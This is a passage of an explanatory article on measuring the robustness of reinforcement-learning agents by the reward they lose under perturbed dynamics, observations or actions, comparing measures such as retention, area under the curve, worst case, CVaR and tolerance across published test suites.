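# Reward degradation under environment perturbation as a measure of robustness in reinforcement learning

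## What does it mean to measure robustness by lost reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. An agent can do very well in the conditions it was trained in but badly when those conditions change slightly. For example, a simulated robot that walks on one floor may fall on a slightly more slippery one. Researchers call an agent robust if its performance holds up under such changes. To measure this, they commonly run the trained agent in its usual environment and in altered versions, and report how much reward it loses in the altered ones.

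### A walker and its return

Walker2d, for example, is a standard test task in which an agent controls a simulated two-legged robot. The robot is two-dimensional, with a torso, two thighs, two legs and two feet joined at six hinges. At every time step, the agent receives 17 numbers describing the positions and velocities of the body parts, and outputs six torques to apply at the hinges. The environment consists of the body, the floor, the physics that determines how the body moves from one state to the next, and the rule that assigns reward. The agent's rule for turning readings into torques is its policy, written π.

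According to the documentation of Gym, an older software package that includes the walker, the reward at each step has three parts: a bonus for staying upright, a term that is positive when the walker moves forward, and a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps by default, and the Farama Foundation's documentation gives the same figure for Gymnasium, Gym's successor. The episode ends early if the walker's height or tilt leaves a permitted range. The return is the total reward over the episode. Returns vary because each episode starts from a slightly different random position, so testers estimate the expected return by averaging over many episodes.

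Now let δ stand for an alteration of the environment, and write

```
J(π, δ) = E[ r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_T ]
```

for the expected return of policy π in the environment altered by δ, where T is the step at which the episode ends. Setting δ = 0 gives the baseline environment, which most of the literature calls "nominal". For floor friction, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, take 0.7 as the walker's reference value. An alteration of δ = −0.4 then means a floor with friction 0.3, and the lost reward is J(π, 0) − J(π, −0.4). Repeating the test at many values of δ gives a degradation curve, which different authors boil down to a single number in different ways.

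The policy is frozen during the test, meaning it no longer learns. Zouitine and colleagues use this to distinguish robustness from resilience. Robustness emphasizes maintaining performance without further training. A frozen policy with memory can still adapt its behavior within an episode based on recent observations.

Different behaviors can lose the same amount of reward. Suppose a walker earns 4 points a step on its usual floor, for a return of 4,000 over a 1,000-step episode. On a slippery floor, it might slow down and earn 3 points a step for the whole episode, or keep its pace and fall at step 750. Both cases return 3,000, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to put the controller on a real machine. A walker that stands still also collects the bonus for staying upright at every step, so a return well above zero does not prove that it walked.

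### Where a perturbation enters, and in what manner

Friction belongs to the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state from the present state and action. Other parts of the exchange between agent and environment can be perturbed too. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library with a set of tests, sorts perturbations by where they enter that exchange. The examples in the right-hand column below are settings it uses on Hopper, which is similar to the walker but has one leg.

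| Point of entry | What happens to the walker | Example setting on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Body, floor or motors respond differently to the same torques | Actuator gearing at 0.8 times its usual value |
| Observations | The agent reads wrong positions or velocities | Random error with standard deviation 0.10 |
| Actions | The hinges receive torques the agent did not choose | 0.05 added to every actuator command |
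| Timing | The torques take effect late | A delay of one control step, 8 milliseconds |
| Reward | The learner receives wrong feedback | Random error with standard deviation 0.5, in training only |

They list a sixth point of entry, semantics, which covers changes in appearance or in the objects and goals of a task. It matters for robots that steer by camera, but the walker has no camera.

Reward fits poorly in this list because the walker's policy reads only positions and velocities, so once frozen it cannot react to a corrupted reward signal. Its gait stays the same, and only the measured score could change. That is presumably why Chen and colleagues corrupt the reward while the agent learns and then test the result in the baseline environment.

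Changes to the dynamics, the case that the classical theory covers, did the most damage when Chen and colleagues tested two of their strongest algorithms under several perturbations at once, on Hopper and on an arm that pushes an object. On the pushing task, the masses of the arm's links ranged from 0.03 to 32 times their usual values, so the ranking of perturbations partly reflects how large the testers made each one.

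How a perturbation is applied matters as much as where it enters. The simplest kind is a fixed change, such as keeping the gearing at 0.8 for the whole episode. The gearing can also vary during the episode. In one Hopper setting it falls gradually from 1.0 to 0.8 over 1,000 steps, and in another it cycles between 0.8 and 1.2. Random noise introduces a new error at each step, while an adversary chooses the error that reduces reward the most, within some limit.

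The meaning of δ changes when the perturbation is adversarial. With a fixed change or random noise, every agent meets the same altered environment, at least on average. An adversary tailors the perturbation to the policy being tested. In the Hopper tests, for example, the observation attack searches within a set radius for a false reading that changes the policy's output. Two agents tested this way share only the radius, so δ stands for that limit instead of a particular environment. Magnitudes are also not directly comparable across different manners of perturbation, such as random and adversarial. Chen and colleagues set their random observation errors at 0.10 and their adversarial ones at 0.02 and 0.05, but an adversarial 0.05 is not necessarily half as severe as a random 0.10. They fully specify a perturbation with seven fields: the point of entry, the quantity changed, the manner, the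 magnitude, how often a value is redrawn, an optional schedule over time, and a random seed.

Performance under one type of perturbation poorly predicts performance under another. Among the methods that learn by interacting with the environment, a version of domain randomization (training in environments whose parameters vary at random within a set range) performed best in these tests under changed dynamics and delayed actions. A method that trains against an adversary that perturbs observations performed best under perturbed observations, and also under perturbed actions, which it was not designed to handle. Chen and colleagues conclude that the type of perturbation a method is designed for does not determine which type it will handle best.

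### Perturbation in training and at test

A perturbation may be present during training, testing, or both. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "post-training" test, where the perturbation appears only after training, from an "in-training" one, where it is present during both training and testing. They ran standard algorithms on HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, with random noise on the observations or the actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and faster when the agents had not trained with the noise.

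Terminology varies between papers. Chen and colleagues also write "in-training perturbation", but they mean a perturbation during learning followed by a test in the baseline environment. A reader who assumes the phrase means the same thing in both papers will misread the result. Perturbation at test time, with the policy frozen, is essential to a degradation measure. Training conditions are a separate matter, but they strongly affect whether a comparison between two agents is fair.

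### The robust training objective

"Robust" also describes a goal of training, and this goal is older than the test suites. Its standard references are Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. A Markov decision process is the mathematical model behind the walker example: states, actions, rewards, and a transition model that gives the probability of each next state. In practice people estimate those probabilities from data, compute the best policy for the estimate, and then find that the policy does badly because the estimate was a little off. The remedy is to replace the single transition model with a set 𝒫 of candidate models and to solve

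```
max over π   min over P in 𝒫   J(π, P)
```

Here J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π when the transition model is P. The formula scores each policy by its lowest expected return across the models in the set, then selects the policy with the highest score. In *Robust dynamic programming*, the technical report that preceded the journal article, Iyengar (2002) describes this as a contest in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an adversary who has seen it picks the model that minimises the reward.

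Solving the problem efficiently requires an assumption that Iyengar calls rectangularity, which is that the adversary's choice in one state does not limit its choices in later ones. The solution can then be calculated backwards one step at a time, as in ordinary dynamic programming. The walker does not fit this assumption well, because its torso has the same mass in every stance, and an adversary free to choose a new mass at each step could create dynamics that no walker with a fixed mass has. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui compare an adversary who fixes the transition model once with one who may vary it over time. The varying adversary can do at least as much harm, but the problem against it is easier to solve, so they use it as an approximation. Zouitine and colleagues, whose sets of masses and frictions are not rectangular,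 therefore warn that algorithms trained against a step-by-step adversary may learn a different policy from the one the formula defines.

The objective is undefined until someone specifies the set 𝒫. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses past observations to construct a set that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, before the search for a policy begins. Nilim and El Ghaoui report that in a path-planning example, a robust strategy gave a much better worst-case travel time even though they had only crudely guessed the level of uncertainty. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and they still needed some estimate of the uncertainty.

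Unlike the training objective, a degradation measure is applied to a finished policy, however it was trained, and records how its return changes when the environment is altered. The two overlap in the worst-case return, the minimum of J(π, δ) over a range of altered environments, which testers can compute for any policy. Nilim and El Ghaoui give a separate recursion for the worst-case value of a strategy that has already been chosen. Testers can therefore compute a worst-case return for an agent that never met a perturbation in training, or test an agent trained on one set of perturbations against another. The training objective is a high worst-case return, with no term for the return in the baseline environment, so it doesn't account for the size of the drop between the two.

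### Three test suites

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS), by Zouitine and colleagues, focuses on dynamics. It has six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including the walker, and specifies ranges for a set of physical parameters in each. Testers run the frozen policy at every point on an even grid over those ranges and report the worst and average results. The published experiments compare five algorithms on five of the tasks, with ten training runs each.

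Robust-Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues, has more than sixty tasks in control, robotics, safety-constrained learning and multi-agent learning. Users configure their own tests by choosing a task, what to perturb (the observation, action or environment), how to perturb it, and how often. One available adversary is a large language model that takes the current state and reward and generates a false state. The published experiments cover some of these combinations.

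RobustRLlib, dated October 2026, is the most recent of the three. Chen and colleagues implement 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones and test them on 273 perturbation configurations, though not every algorithm is tested on every configuration. In the main comparison, they train 20 algorithms, each by its own procedure, then freeze the learned policies and test them on a common grid of altered environments for each task. The perturbations include delays and semantic changes as well as the usual kinds. Further tests cover a humanoid robot, a robot arm that opens a drawer, and a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot using camera images and instructions in words.

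### Three meanings of "baseline", and the range

In this literature, "baseline" can refer to an environment, a return or an agent. Suppose a walker earns a return of 4,000 at friction 0.7 and 3,000 at friction 0.3.

The measured loss depends on the choice of baseline environment, which here is the floor with friction 0.7. If the baseline were 0.5, where the same walker might earn a return of 3,600, the loss at 0.3 would be 600 instead of 1,000.

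Testers compare the loss with the baseline return. Relative to the walker's own baseline of 4,000, the loss is a quarter. Chen and colleagues instead score every agent on a scale between two fixed returns per task. For the walker, these are 1.63, the return of a policy that acts at random, and 4,592.3, the return of an expert. On that scale, the walker's score falls 21.8 points, from 87.1 to 65.3.

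The baseline agent is the competing algorithm an agent is compared with. If another algorithm returns 2,600 at friction 0.3, the first walker is 400 ahead of it there, and that lead is separate from the 1,000 the walker lost. Gu and colleagues use "baselines" in this sense, for the algorithms they compare. Zouitine and colleagues use the word both for the algorithms and for the score of one standard algorithm, which is the zero of their scale. In their usage, a baseline agent therefore also supplies the baseline return.

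A fourth choice is the perturbation range, the set of altered environments used in the test. In their hardest walker test, Zouitine and colleagues vary friction from 0.1 to 4.0 (reference 0.7), torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 (reference 3.53) and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0 (reference 3.93). The lightest torso has about 3% of its usual mass. In their main grid, Chen and colleagues vary the walker's body shape, its actuator gearing and gravity one at a time, each between 0.6 and 1.4 times its usual value.

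## How are returns under perturbation reduced to one number?

A degradation curve gives one return for each perturbation magnitude. When two agents' curves cross, neither agent is better everywhere, so a tester who wants to rank them has to reduce each curve to a single number. The common ways of doing this can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Take two made-up agents, A and B, with these expected returns in the baseline environment (δ = 0) and at four perturbation magnitudes:

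| Magnitude δ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3,000 | 2,800 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Agent B | 2,000 | 1,950 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |

A's return starts higher but drops sharply after a magnitude of 0.2, while B's starts lower and declines slowly. With linear interpolation between the points, the curves cross at about 0.24. The next table shows the usual measures calculated from these ten numbers.

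| Measure | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at 0.2 | How much does the agent earn in this altered environment? | 2,400 | 1,900 |
| Absolute drop at 0.2 | How much reward does the alteration cost the agent? | 600 | 100 |
| Retention at 0.2 | What share of its usual return does the agent keep? | 80% | 95% |
| Mean over the five magnitudes | How much does it earn on average over the tested environments? | 1,880 | 1,770 |
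| Area under the curve, divided by the width of the range | How much does it earn on average if every magnitude from 0 to 0.4 is equally likely? | 1,950 | 1,800 |
| Worst-case return | How little does it earn in the hardest tested environment? | 200 | 1,300 |
| Average of the worst two (CVaR at 40%) | How much does it earn in the hardest 40% of tested environments? | 600 | 1,500 |
| Tolerance for a required return of 2,200 | How far can the environment change before the return falls below 2,200? | 0.21 | Never reaches 2,200 |
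| Tolerance for a required return of 1,500 | How far can it change before the return falls below 1,500? | 0.26 | 0.35 |

A leads in four rows and B in five.

### One altered environment

Four measures use a single magnitude:

```
return           J(π, δ)
absolute drop    J(π, 0) − J(π, δ)
retention        J(π, δ) / J(π, 0)
relative drop    1 − J(π, δ) / J(π, 0)
```

The plain return is the right figure for someone who knows which altered environment the agent will work in. At 0.2, A is the better choice because it earns 500 more than B. But the return alone can't show whether an agent lost anything relative to the baseline environment. For example, an agent that earns 1,900 everywhere loses nothing, yet it has the same return at 0.2 as B.

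Gu and colleagues say they usually measure robustness by performance in "the original (deployment) environment", and they mention the average, the worst case and CVaR as alternatives. The quoted phrase is a little ambiguous, since the original environment and the deployment environment may differ. On either reading, their usual metric is the return itself rather than the drop in return, so readers have to compare two of their results to find how much a perturbation reduces reward.

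The absolute drop measures the lost reward directly. It favors agents that earn little to begin with, because they have little to lose. At 0.2, B's drop of 100 looks far better than A's 600, although A still earns more under the perturbation. Testers also can't average drops across tasks, because one task may give ten points a step and another a tenth of a point.

Dividing by the agent's own baseline return removes the units, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves retention unchanged, although adding a constant to every reward does change it. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses the relative drop to compare robustness, counting a method as more robust if it loses less than its competitors under the same severity. Under mild changes to how the simulated body can move, its own method's score fell from 67.4 to 54.4, a relative drop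 of 19.3%, while both competitors lost more than half of theirs. These percentages alone don't show which method scored highest after the change, because that also depends on each method's baseline score.

Retention also leaves out the size of the perturbation. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. At the largest levels they measured, the model kept 0.95 of its baseline performance under changed gravity and 0.33 under image blur. Changing the brightness altered the camera frames about seven times as much as the blur did but barely reduced performance, so the amount of visible change did not predict the damage.

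In *AgentComm-Bench*, Bansal and Gangwani (2026) make a stronger claim for the relative drop. They express it as a percentage, call it the "normalized performance drop", and say that it enables "fair comparison of methods with different baselines". They test teams of four agents on a 20-by-20 grid while messages between the agents arrive late, get lost or carry wrong content. In the navigation task, a coordinator sends each agent its next waypoint, and the score is the share of waypoints the team reaches. The agents follow hand-written rules instead of learned policies, and the score is not a return, but the same measures apply unchanged.

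Bansal and Gangwani's own results count against ranking methods by percentage drop. One of their five methods, No-Comm, exchanges no messages, so its agents wander at random and reach 3.6% of the waypoints. Bad communication can't hurt them, so their drop is 0%, the best possible. With the Full-Comm method, agents share everything they have and reach 96.7% of the waypoints when communication is perfect. At the highest severity of each of the six impairments, they lose 68.4% of that on average but still reach about 31% of the waypoints, more than eight times as many as No-Comm. Bansal and Gangwani acknowledge the problem, calling No-Comm "trivially robust", but they keep it in the ranking.

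The relative drop does work for comparing the other four methods, which all start from 96.7% in navigation. But because the baselines are equal, the method with the smallest relative drop also has the highest score after the perturbation. Normalization changes the ranking only where the baselines differ, which is the case their claim is about.

### The whole range

A measurement at one perturbation magnitude depends heavily on which magnitude the tester picked. Bansal and Gangwani found that navigation with Full-Comm lost 97.4% of its baseline score when agents worked from the oldest information tested, a delay of twenty steps, and 96.3% when bandwidth fell to zero. Although the final losses were similar, the score dropped sharply at a delay of eight steps but declined gradually as bandwidth shrank.

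Averaging over the range uses the whole curve. For tested magnitudes δ_1 to δ_N, in increasing order, the mean and the area are

```
mean   = (1/N) × [ J(π, δ_1) + J(π, δ_2) + ... + J(π, δ_N) ]

area   = sum over i from 1 to N−1 of
         (δ_{i+1} − δ_i) × [ J(π, δ_i) + J(π, δ_{i+1}) ] / 2
```

The area formula is the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the strips below them. For A, the four strips have average heights of 2,900, 2,600, 1,700 and 600, and each is 0.1 wide, so the total area is 780. Dividing by the width of the range, 0.4, gives an average return of 1,950.

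The mean and the area weight the tests differently. If testers add measurements at δ = 0.05 and 0.15 that fall exactly on the straight lines, A's area stays at 780, but its mean rises from 1,880 to 2,129, only because more of the tests lie where A does well. The mean also changes when testers leave out the baseline environment. Over the four perturbed environments, A averages 1,600 and B averages 1,712.5, so B now leads. Anyone reporting "average return under perturbation" should therefore state whether the average includes δ = 0.

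Any such average implies an assumption about how often each environment will occur. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that, in training, maximizing the mean return over transition models is risk-neutral and assumes a known distribution over the model's parameters. An even grid weights environments uniformly, usually without any claim that they occur equally often. The result also depends on where the range ends, and stopping at 0.2 would put A much further ahead.

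An overall average can also hide how results change with the severity of the perturbation. Chen and colleagues rescale each return relative to two fixed anchors, then average over the settings of each physical factor, then over the factors within each task, then over the tasks. This order keeps a factor with many tested settings from outweighing one with few. They don't clip the scores, so an agent whose return falls below the lower anchor contributes a negative number to the average instead of a zero. The lead of robust methods over standard ones shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest of four severity levels to 5.1 at the most severe, so about half of the advantage disappeared under the perturbations for which people presumably want robust methods most.

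#### What to divide the area by

Authors usually divide the area by some reference score, so that results from different tasks fit on one scale. *ARB4WM* (2026), a set of tests for agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings from camera images, divides the area by the width of the range and by a fixed constant, 1,000 on one group of tasks and 1 on the other. Bansal and Gangwani divide by the method's own score under perfect communication. The choice is enough to reverse the order of A and B:

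| Divisor | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed 3,000 for both agents | 65% | 60% |
| The agent's own baseline return | 65% | 90% |

Dividing the area by the same number for every agent doesn't change the ranking. Dividing by each agent's own baseline return gives that agent's average retention over the range. This has all the weaknesses of retention, and No-Comm, for example, scores 100%. A measure's name doesn't reliably show which divisor it uses. *ARB4WM* calls its measure "clean-normalized", where "clean" means unperturbed, and a reader could easily mistake this for division by each agent's own clean score.

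The area shows differences that the baseline return misses. On robot-arm tasks in *ARB4WM*, the four agents succeeded in 97% to 100% of clean episodes. Under random changes to the pixels, three of them had areas between 0.87 and 0.93, while the fourth, Dreamer-Pro, had 0.63. The area can also differ greatly from the endpoint, as Bansal and Gangwani's results show. Their method, ResilientComm, sends every message twice. When 80% of messages are lost, it reaches 21.9% of the waypoints, or about 23% of its baseline score, but its area over all tested loss rates is 78.3%. For Full-Comm, the two figures are 10% and 57.1%. Which figure to quote depends on whether the user expects to lose 80% of messages often.

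Bansal and Gangwani also measure rank stability by ranking the methods at each severity and reporting how the order changes. For A and B, this would show that A ranks first up to 0.2 and B from 0.3 on, which an average would hide. In their object-detection task, all five methods scored 95.8 under perfect communication. When agents received stale or conflicting data, the four communicating methods fell to 14.0 while No-Comm stayed at 95.8, so communicating hurt performance. Ranks omit the size of the gaps, so a lead of one point and a lead of eighty are treated the same. Bansal and Gangwani therefore recommend publishing the clean score and at least one full curve alongside the drops and ranks.

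Plotting return against the size of the perturbation is often the simplest remedy. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method did as well as or better than its competitors as physical parameters moved away from their usual values, except when the cart under a balancing pole became much heavier. Most methods, including the new one, then moved toward failure. The plot shows this exception, but an average over cart masses could have hidden it.

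### The hard end of the range

Testers who care mainly about failures look at the worst-case return, the minimum of J(π, δ) over the perturbation range. This is 200 for A and 1,300 for B. *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) uses the same quantity for any set of environments and calls it the robust policy value. It also points out that finding the policy with the best worst case is impossible without further assumptions if some of the environments are unobserved. Testing on a grid has a milder form of this problem, because the grid contains only some of the environments in the range. The lowest return on the grid can be higher than the true worst case but never lower, and a finer grid may reveal a lower return.

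The worst-case return also depends on only one environment. An agent that earns 1,300 at every magnitude would tie with B, even though B earns more at four of the five.

Averaging over the worst fraction of environments is a compromise. The usual name is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For N equally weighted environments, sort the returns from lowest to highest, J_(1) to J_(N), choose a fraction α, and let k = αN:

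```
CVaR at α = (1/k) × [ J_(1) + J_(2) + ... + J_(k) ]
```

If k is not a whole number, the last return gets partial weight. The measure equals the worst return when α = 1/N and the mean when α = 1, so a smaller α makes it more pessimistic. In the example, B scores higher for every α up to 0.89, and A scores higher above that. A's advantage in the mean therefore comes almost entirely from the baseline environment.

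*Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019) uses "worst-case loss" to mean the CVaR of the loss, which can mislead readers because CVaR is an average over bad cases, not the single worst one. Because this score and the average loss are both summaries, the paper also plots the results separately for each value of the model's parameters.

The fraction can be taken over environments, as above, or over individual episodes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* refers to the worst percentile of trajectories, which means episodes. Suppose a walker in one environment earns 3,000 in nine episodes out of ten and nothing in the tenth, because it falls at once. Its expected return is 2,700. A CVaR over environments uses only this average, which doesn't show the fall, while a CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes is zero.

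#### Average and worst case in RRLS

The difference between the average and the worst case shows up in real data too. Zouitine and colleagues report both for their grid of altered environments. To put five tasks on one scale, they transform each score v as follows:

```
normalized score = (v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|
```

TD3 is a standard learning algorithm that trained only in the baseline environment. M2TD3 is a robust version of it, which trains against an adversary that chooses the physical parameters. TD3 therefore scores 0 by construction, and M2TD3 scores 1 wherever it beats TD3. The averages over the five tasks were:

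| Algorithm | Average-case score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RARL (an adversary applies outside forces) | −0.3 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP (an adversary interferes with the actions) | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomization has the best average score and M2TD3 the best worst-case score, as expected, since each optimizes for the measure it leads on. RARL beats TD3 in the worst environment but has a lower average score overall and on three of the five tasks. Zouitine and colleagues take this as a sign that robust algorithms can produce policies of little practical use. That seems fair if the hardest environments in the grid are rare in practice, but less so if the machine will have to work in them.

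The normalization sets TD3's return to zero and M2TD3's to one, separately in each column. Suppose TD3 and M2TD3 earn 500 and 1,500 in the worst case, and 3,000 and 3,400 on average. An improvement of 100 points then counts as 0.1 in the worst-case column and 0.25 in the average column. The difference between the two columns is therefore not meaningful, and it does not measure the reward lost between typical and worst conditions.

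A single task can also dominate the average over tasks. NR-MDP's worst-case score is between −0.31 and −0.04 on four tasks and −2.22 on the fifth, where a humanoid has to stand up. That task accounts for about three quarters of the total behind NR-MDP's average of −0.58. Dividing by the gap between TD3 and M2TD3 can have this effect when the two reference algorithms perform about equally well on a task, because a modest difference in return then becomes a large score.

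### Tolerance

All the measures so far give the return under a fixed perturbation. Tolerance is instead how much perturbation the agent can take while still achieving a required return R.

```
tolerance(π, R) = the largest d such that
                  J(π, δ) ≥ R for every δ from 0 to d
```

On a plot of return against perturbation magnitude, tolerance is the magnitude at which the degradation curve falls to the required return. A returns 2,400 at magnitude 0.2 and 1,000 at 0.3, so for a requirement of 2,200, linear interpolation gives a tolerance of 0.2 + 0.1 × (200/1,400), or about 0.21. B's return is below 2,200 even in the baseline environment. For a requirement of 1,500, the same calculation gives 0.26 for A and 0.35 for B. The two curves cross at a return of about 1,817, and A has the higher tolerance only for requirements above that.

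The requirement has to come from the task. If the robot needs a return of at least 2,200 to do its job, B is unsuitable however gently it degrades, and neither retention nor the worst-case return would show this. But tolerance ignores everything beyond the point of failure, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that drops slightly below the requirement from one that collapses. The tested range also limits tolerance, though less than it affects a mean or a minimum. B never falls below 1,200 in that range, so one can only report a tolerance of at least 0.4 for that requirement.

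The words "for every δ from 0 to d" matter because the return sometimes rises again as the perturbation grows. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) found that its agent did better with the body's inertia scaled to 0.5 than to 0.6, although 0.5 is further from the usual value. The paper attributes this to a training procedure that concentrates on difficult parameter values. If the required return lies between these two returns, the agent fails at 0.6 and passes at 0.5. A tester who reported the largest change at which the agent passes would then overstate its tolerance, because the reported range would include a failure. A tester using a coarse grid that skips 0.6 would make the same mistake without noticing.

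#### A tolerance with a proof

Testing can't rule out an untested perturbation that does more damage. For changes to an agent's observations, *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) proves a tolerance instead, which it calls a certified radius. The proof applies to a policy that acts on readings with random noise of standard deviation σ. The tester samples episodes, notes the lowest return r, and computes a lower bound p on the probability that an episode earns at least r. The expected return then stays at or above a target ξ as long as the total size of the adversary's changes is no more than

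```
σ × [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(ξ / r) ]
```

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reasoning is short. If returns are never negative, the expected return is at least r times the probability of earning r or more, so the target is safe while that probability stays above ξ/r. The random noise limits how far a change of a given size can push the probability down.

With r = 400, p = 0.99, a target of 200 and σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.1 × (2.33 − 0), or about 0.23. It is measured as the square root of the summed squares of all changes over the episode, so changes spread evenly over 1,000 steps would be about 0.007 each. This is small, but the agent may withstand much more, because the theorem gives only a guaranteed minimum.

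#### Largest loss or smallest budget

The choice between a vertical and a horizontal reading also appears in earlier work on attacks. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) defines two quantities for an adversary that can interfere with an agent a limited number of times per episode. "Robustness" is the largest loss of return the adversary can cause within a given budget of interventions. "Resilience" is the smallest number of interventions that causes the maximum loss. (Zouitine and colleagues use "resilience" differently, associating it with further training.) The paper calls the absolute drop in return "adversarial regret", although regret more commonly means the shortfall from the best return achievable in that environment.

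Their test task is CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step, up to 500. The adversary is itself a reinforcement-learning agent. At each step it decides whether to intervene, and an intervention always succeeds in making the target take the action it values least. Each intervention costs the adversary one point, and at the end of the episode the adversary earns the number of points by which the target fell short of the maximum. Behzadan and Hsu trained one adversary against each of three agents, which had learned with the standard algorithms DQN, PPO2 and A2C:

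| Agent | Loss with at most 5 interventions | Interventions needed for near-total loss |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 462.5 | 6.95 |
| PPO2 | 268.2 | 7.72 |
| A2C | 224 | 8.71 |

The two measures rank the agents in the same order but disagree on how much they differ. With five interventions, the adversary takes twice as many points from DQN as from A2C, yet it needs only about 25% more interventions to make A2C lose nearly all its points. In the averages from the adversaries' training, the difference in interventions is only 8%. Behzadan and Hsu also tried a budget of ten interventions, where the loss differs little between agents because fewer than ten are enough to make each of them lose nearly all its points. The number of interventions needed doesn't depend on a budget chosen in advance, but it does depend on how good the adversary is. Training may not find the attack that needs the fewest interventions,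 so the true minimum could be lower than the figures in the table.

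## What goes wrong when an agent is measured against its own unperturbed return?

The absolute drop, the relative drop and retention all use the agent's own return in the baseline environment as the reference. This is a sensible place to start because the policy is the same in both tests, so the difference between the two returns comes from the alteration and from chance, not from differences in network size or training time. The tester also doesn't need an expert policy, a competing algorithm or an estimate of the best attainable return. On a new task without published reference scores, the agent's own return may be the only reference available.

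*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument about programs that label photographs. Suppose one classifier labels 80% of a standard test set correctly and 75% of a set with different photographs, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second scores one point higher on the new photographs, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it lost only 5 points, while the second lost 14. They argue that a score on the altered test partly reflects how good the classifier is in general, so a technique that only improves accuracy can look like one that improves robustness. They found that this explained many reported improvements.

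An agent's own unperturbed return works best as a reference when a tester evaluates only one agent. Chen and colleagues use retention to compare eight kinds of perturbation on the vision-language-action model that inserts a battery. They score the model by how closely its joints follow a recorded demonstration. All the retention figures have the same denominator, so the division can't change which perturbation does the most damage. Problems arise when a tester compares agents whose unperturbed returns differ.

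### Weak agents have little to lose

A policy that ignores its observations earns the same return however badly a tester corrupts them, so its drop is zero and its retention is 100%, whether it earns 10 points or 10,000. Similarly, a walker that stands still would probably keep most of its bonus for staying upright if the floor became slippery enough to make a fast walker fall. Bansal and Gangwani's No-Comm team had the same advantage.

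The problem also affects agents that do learn something. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, tested agents against an adversary that changes their motor commands by a limited amount at each step. In one of the attacks, called Min-Q, the adversary picks the change that minimizes an estimate of the agent's future reward. The returns below are for HalfCheetah, with the two drops calculated from them:

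| Agent | Baseline return | Return under attack | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR/PR-MDP (trained against an adversary) | 1,461 | 1,323 | 138 | 9% |
| TD3 (standard) | 9,745 | 5,984 | 3,761 | 39% |
| TD3-Noise (trained with random changes to its actions) | 11,167 | 6,379 | 4,788 | 43% |
| OA-TD3 (the new method) | 12,088 | 7,786 | 4,302 | 36% |

Under attack, NR/PR-MDP earns less than a quarter of what standard TD3 earns, yet it is by far the most robust when judged by either drop. Its unperturbed return is 1,461, so even a fall to zero would have been a smaller absolute drop than TD3's.

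The drops are also misleading for comparisons among the stronger agents. OA-TD3 has the highest return both with and without the attack, yet its absolute drop is larger than TD3's. TD3-Noise also has a higher return than TD3 in both conditions, yet both its drops are larger, although its lead of 395 points under attack is small compared with the reported errors of 326 and 221. Training that raises an agent's return in every environment, but most in the baseline, will increase the absolute drop.

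In the first row of the table, NR/PR-MDP stands for two related methods, and Nie and colleagues report the higher of their two scores in each column. The figures 1,461 and 1,323 may therefore belong to different agents, in which case the 9% describes neither. It is still an upper bound on the loss of the method that scored 1,323 under attack, because that method can't have scored more than 1,461 without the attack. Comparing an agent with its own return requires both returns to come from the same agent, and a table of best scores doesn't guarantee that.

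A weak agent's absolute drop in return is almost always small, but its retention may be high or low. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the better of the two NR/PR-MDP methods earned only 705 in the baseline environment, and neither earned more than 184 under the same attack. The method that started at 705 therefore lost at least 74% of its return, compared with 38% for TD3.

The simplest remedy is to report both returns for every agent. If one agent earns more in both environments, as OA-TD3 does in the table, someone choosing between agents for those two environments has no reason to consider the drops at all. The choice is only difficult when one agent leads in the baseline environment and another leads under perturbation. The user then has to decide how much each environment matters, for example by taking a weighted average of the two returns:

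```
w × J(π, 0) + (1 − w) × J(π, δ)
```

A weighted average of baseline and perturbed returns counts both environments equally when the weight w is 0.5. Choosing w is an explicit judgment about how the agent will be used. Using retention, the fraction of baseline return an agent keeps under perturbation, also involves a judgment, but a less visible one, because an agent can improve its score by earning less in the baseline environment. Testers who want to compare drops in return can first require a minimum baseline return, which excludes agents that barely do the task.

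### The zero of the reward scale is arbitrary

Suppose every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, and the task designer adds one point to the reward at each step, whatever the agent does. Every return rises by 1,000 in every environment. The difference in return between any two policies is unchanged, so the best policy is still the best, and the old and new rewards define the same task.

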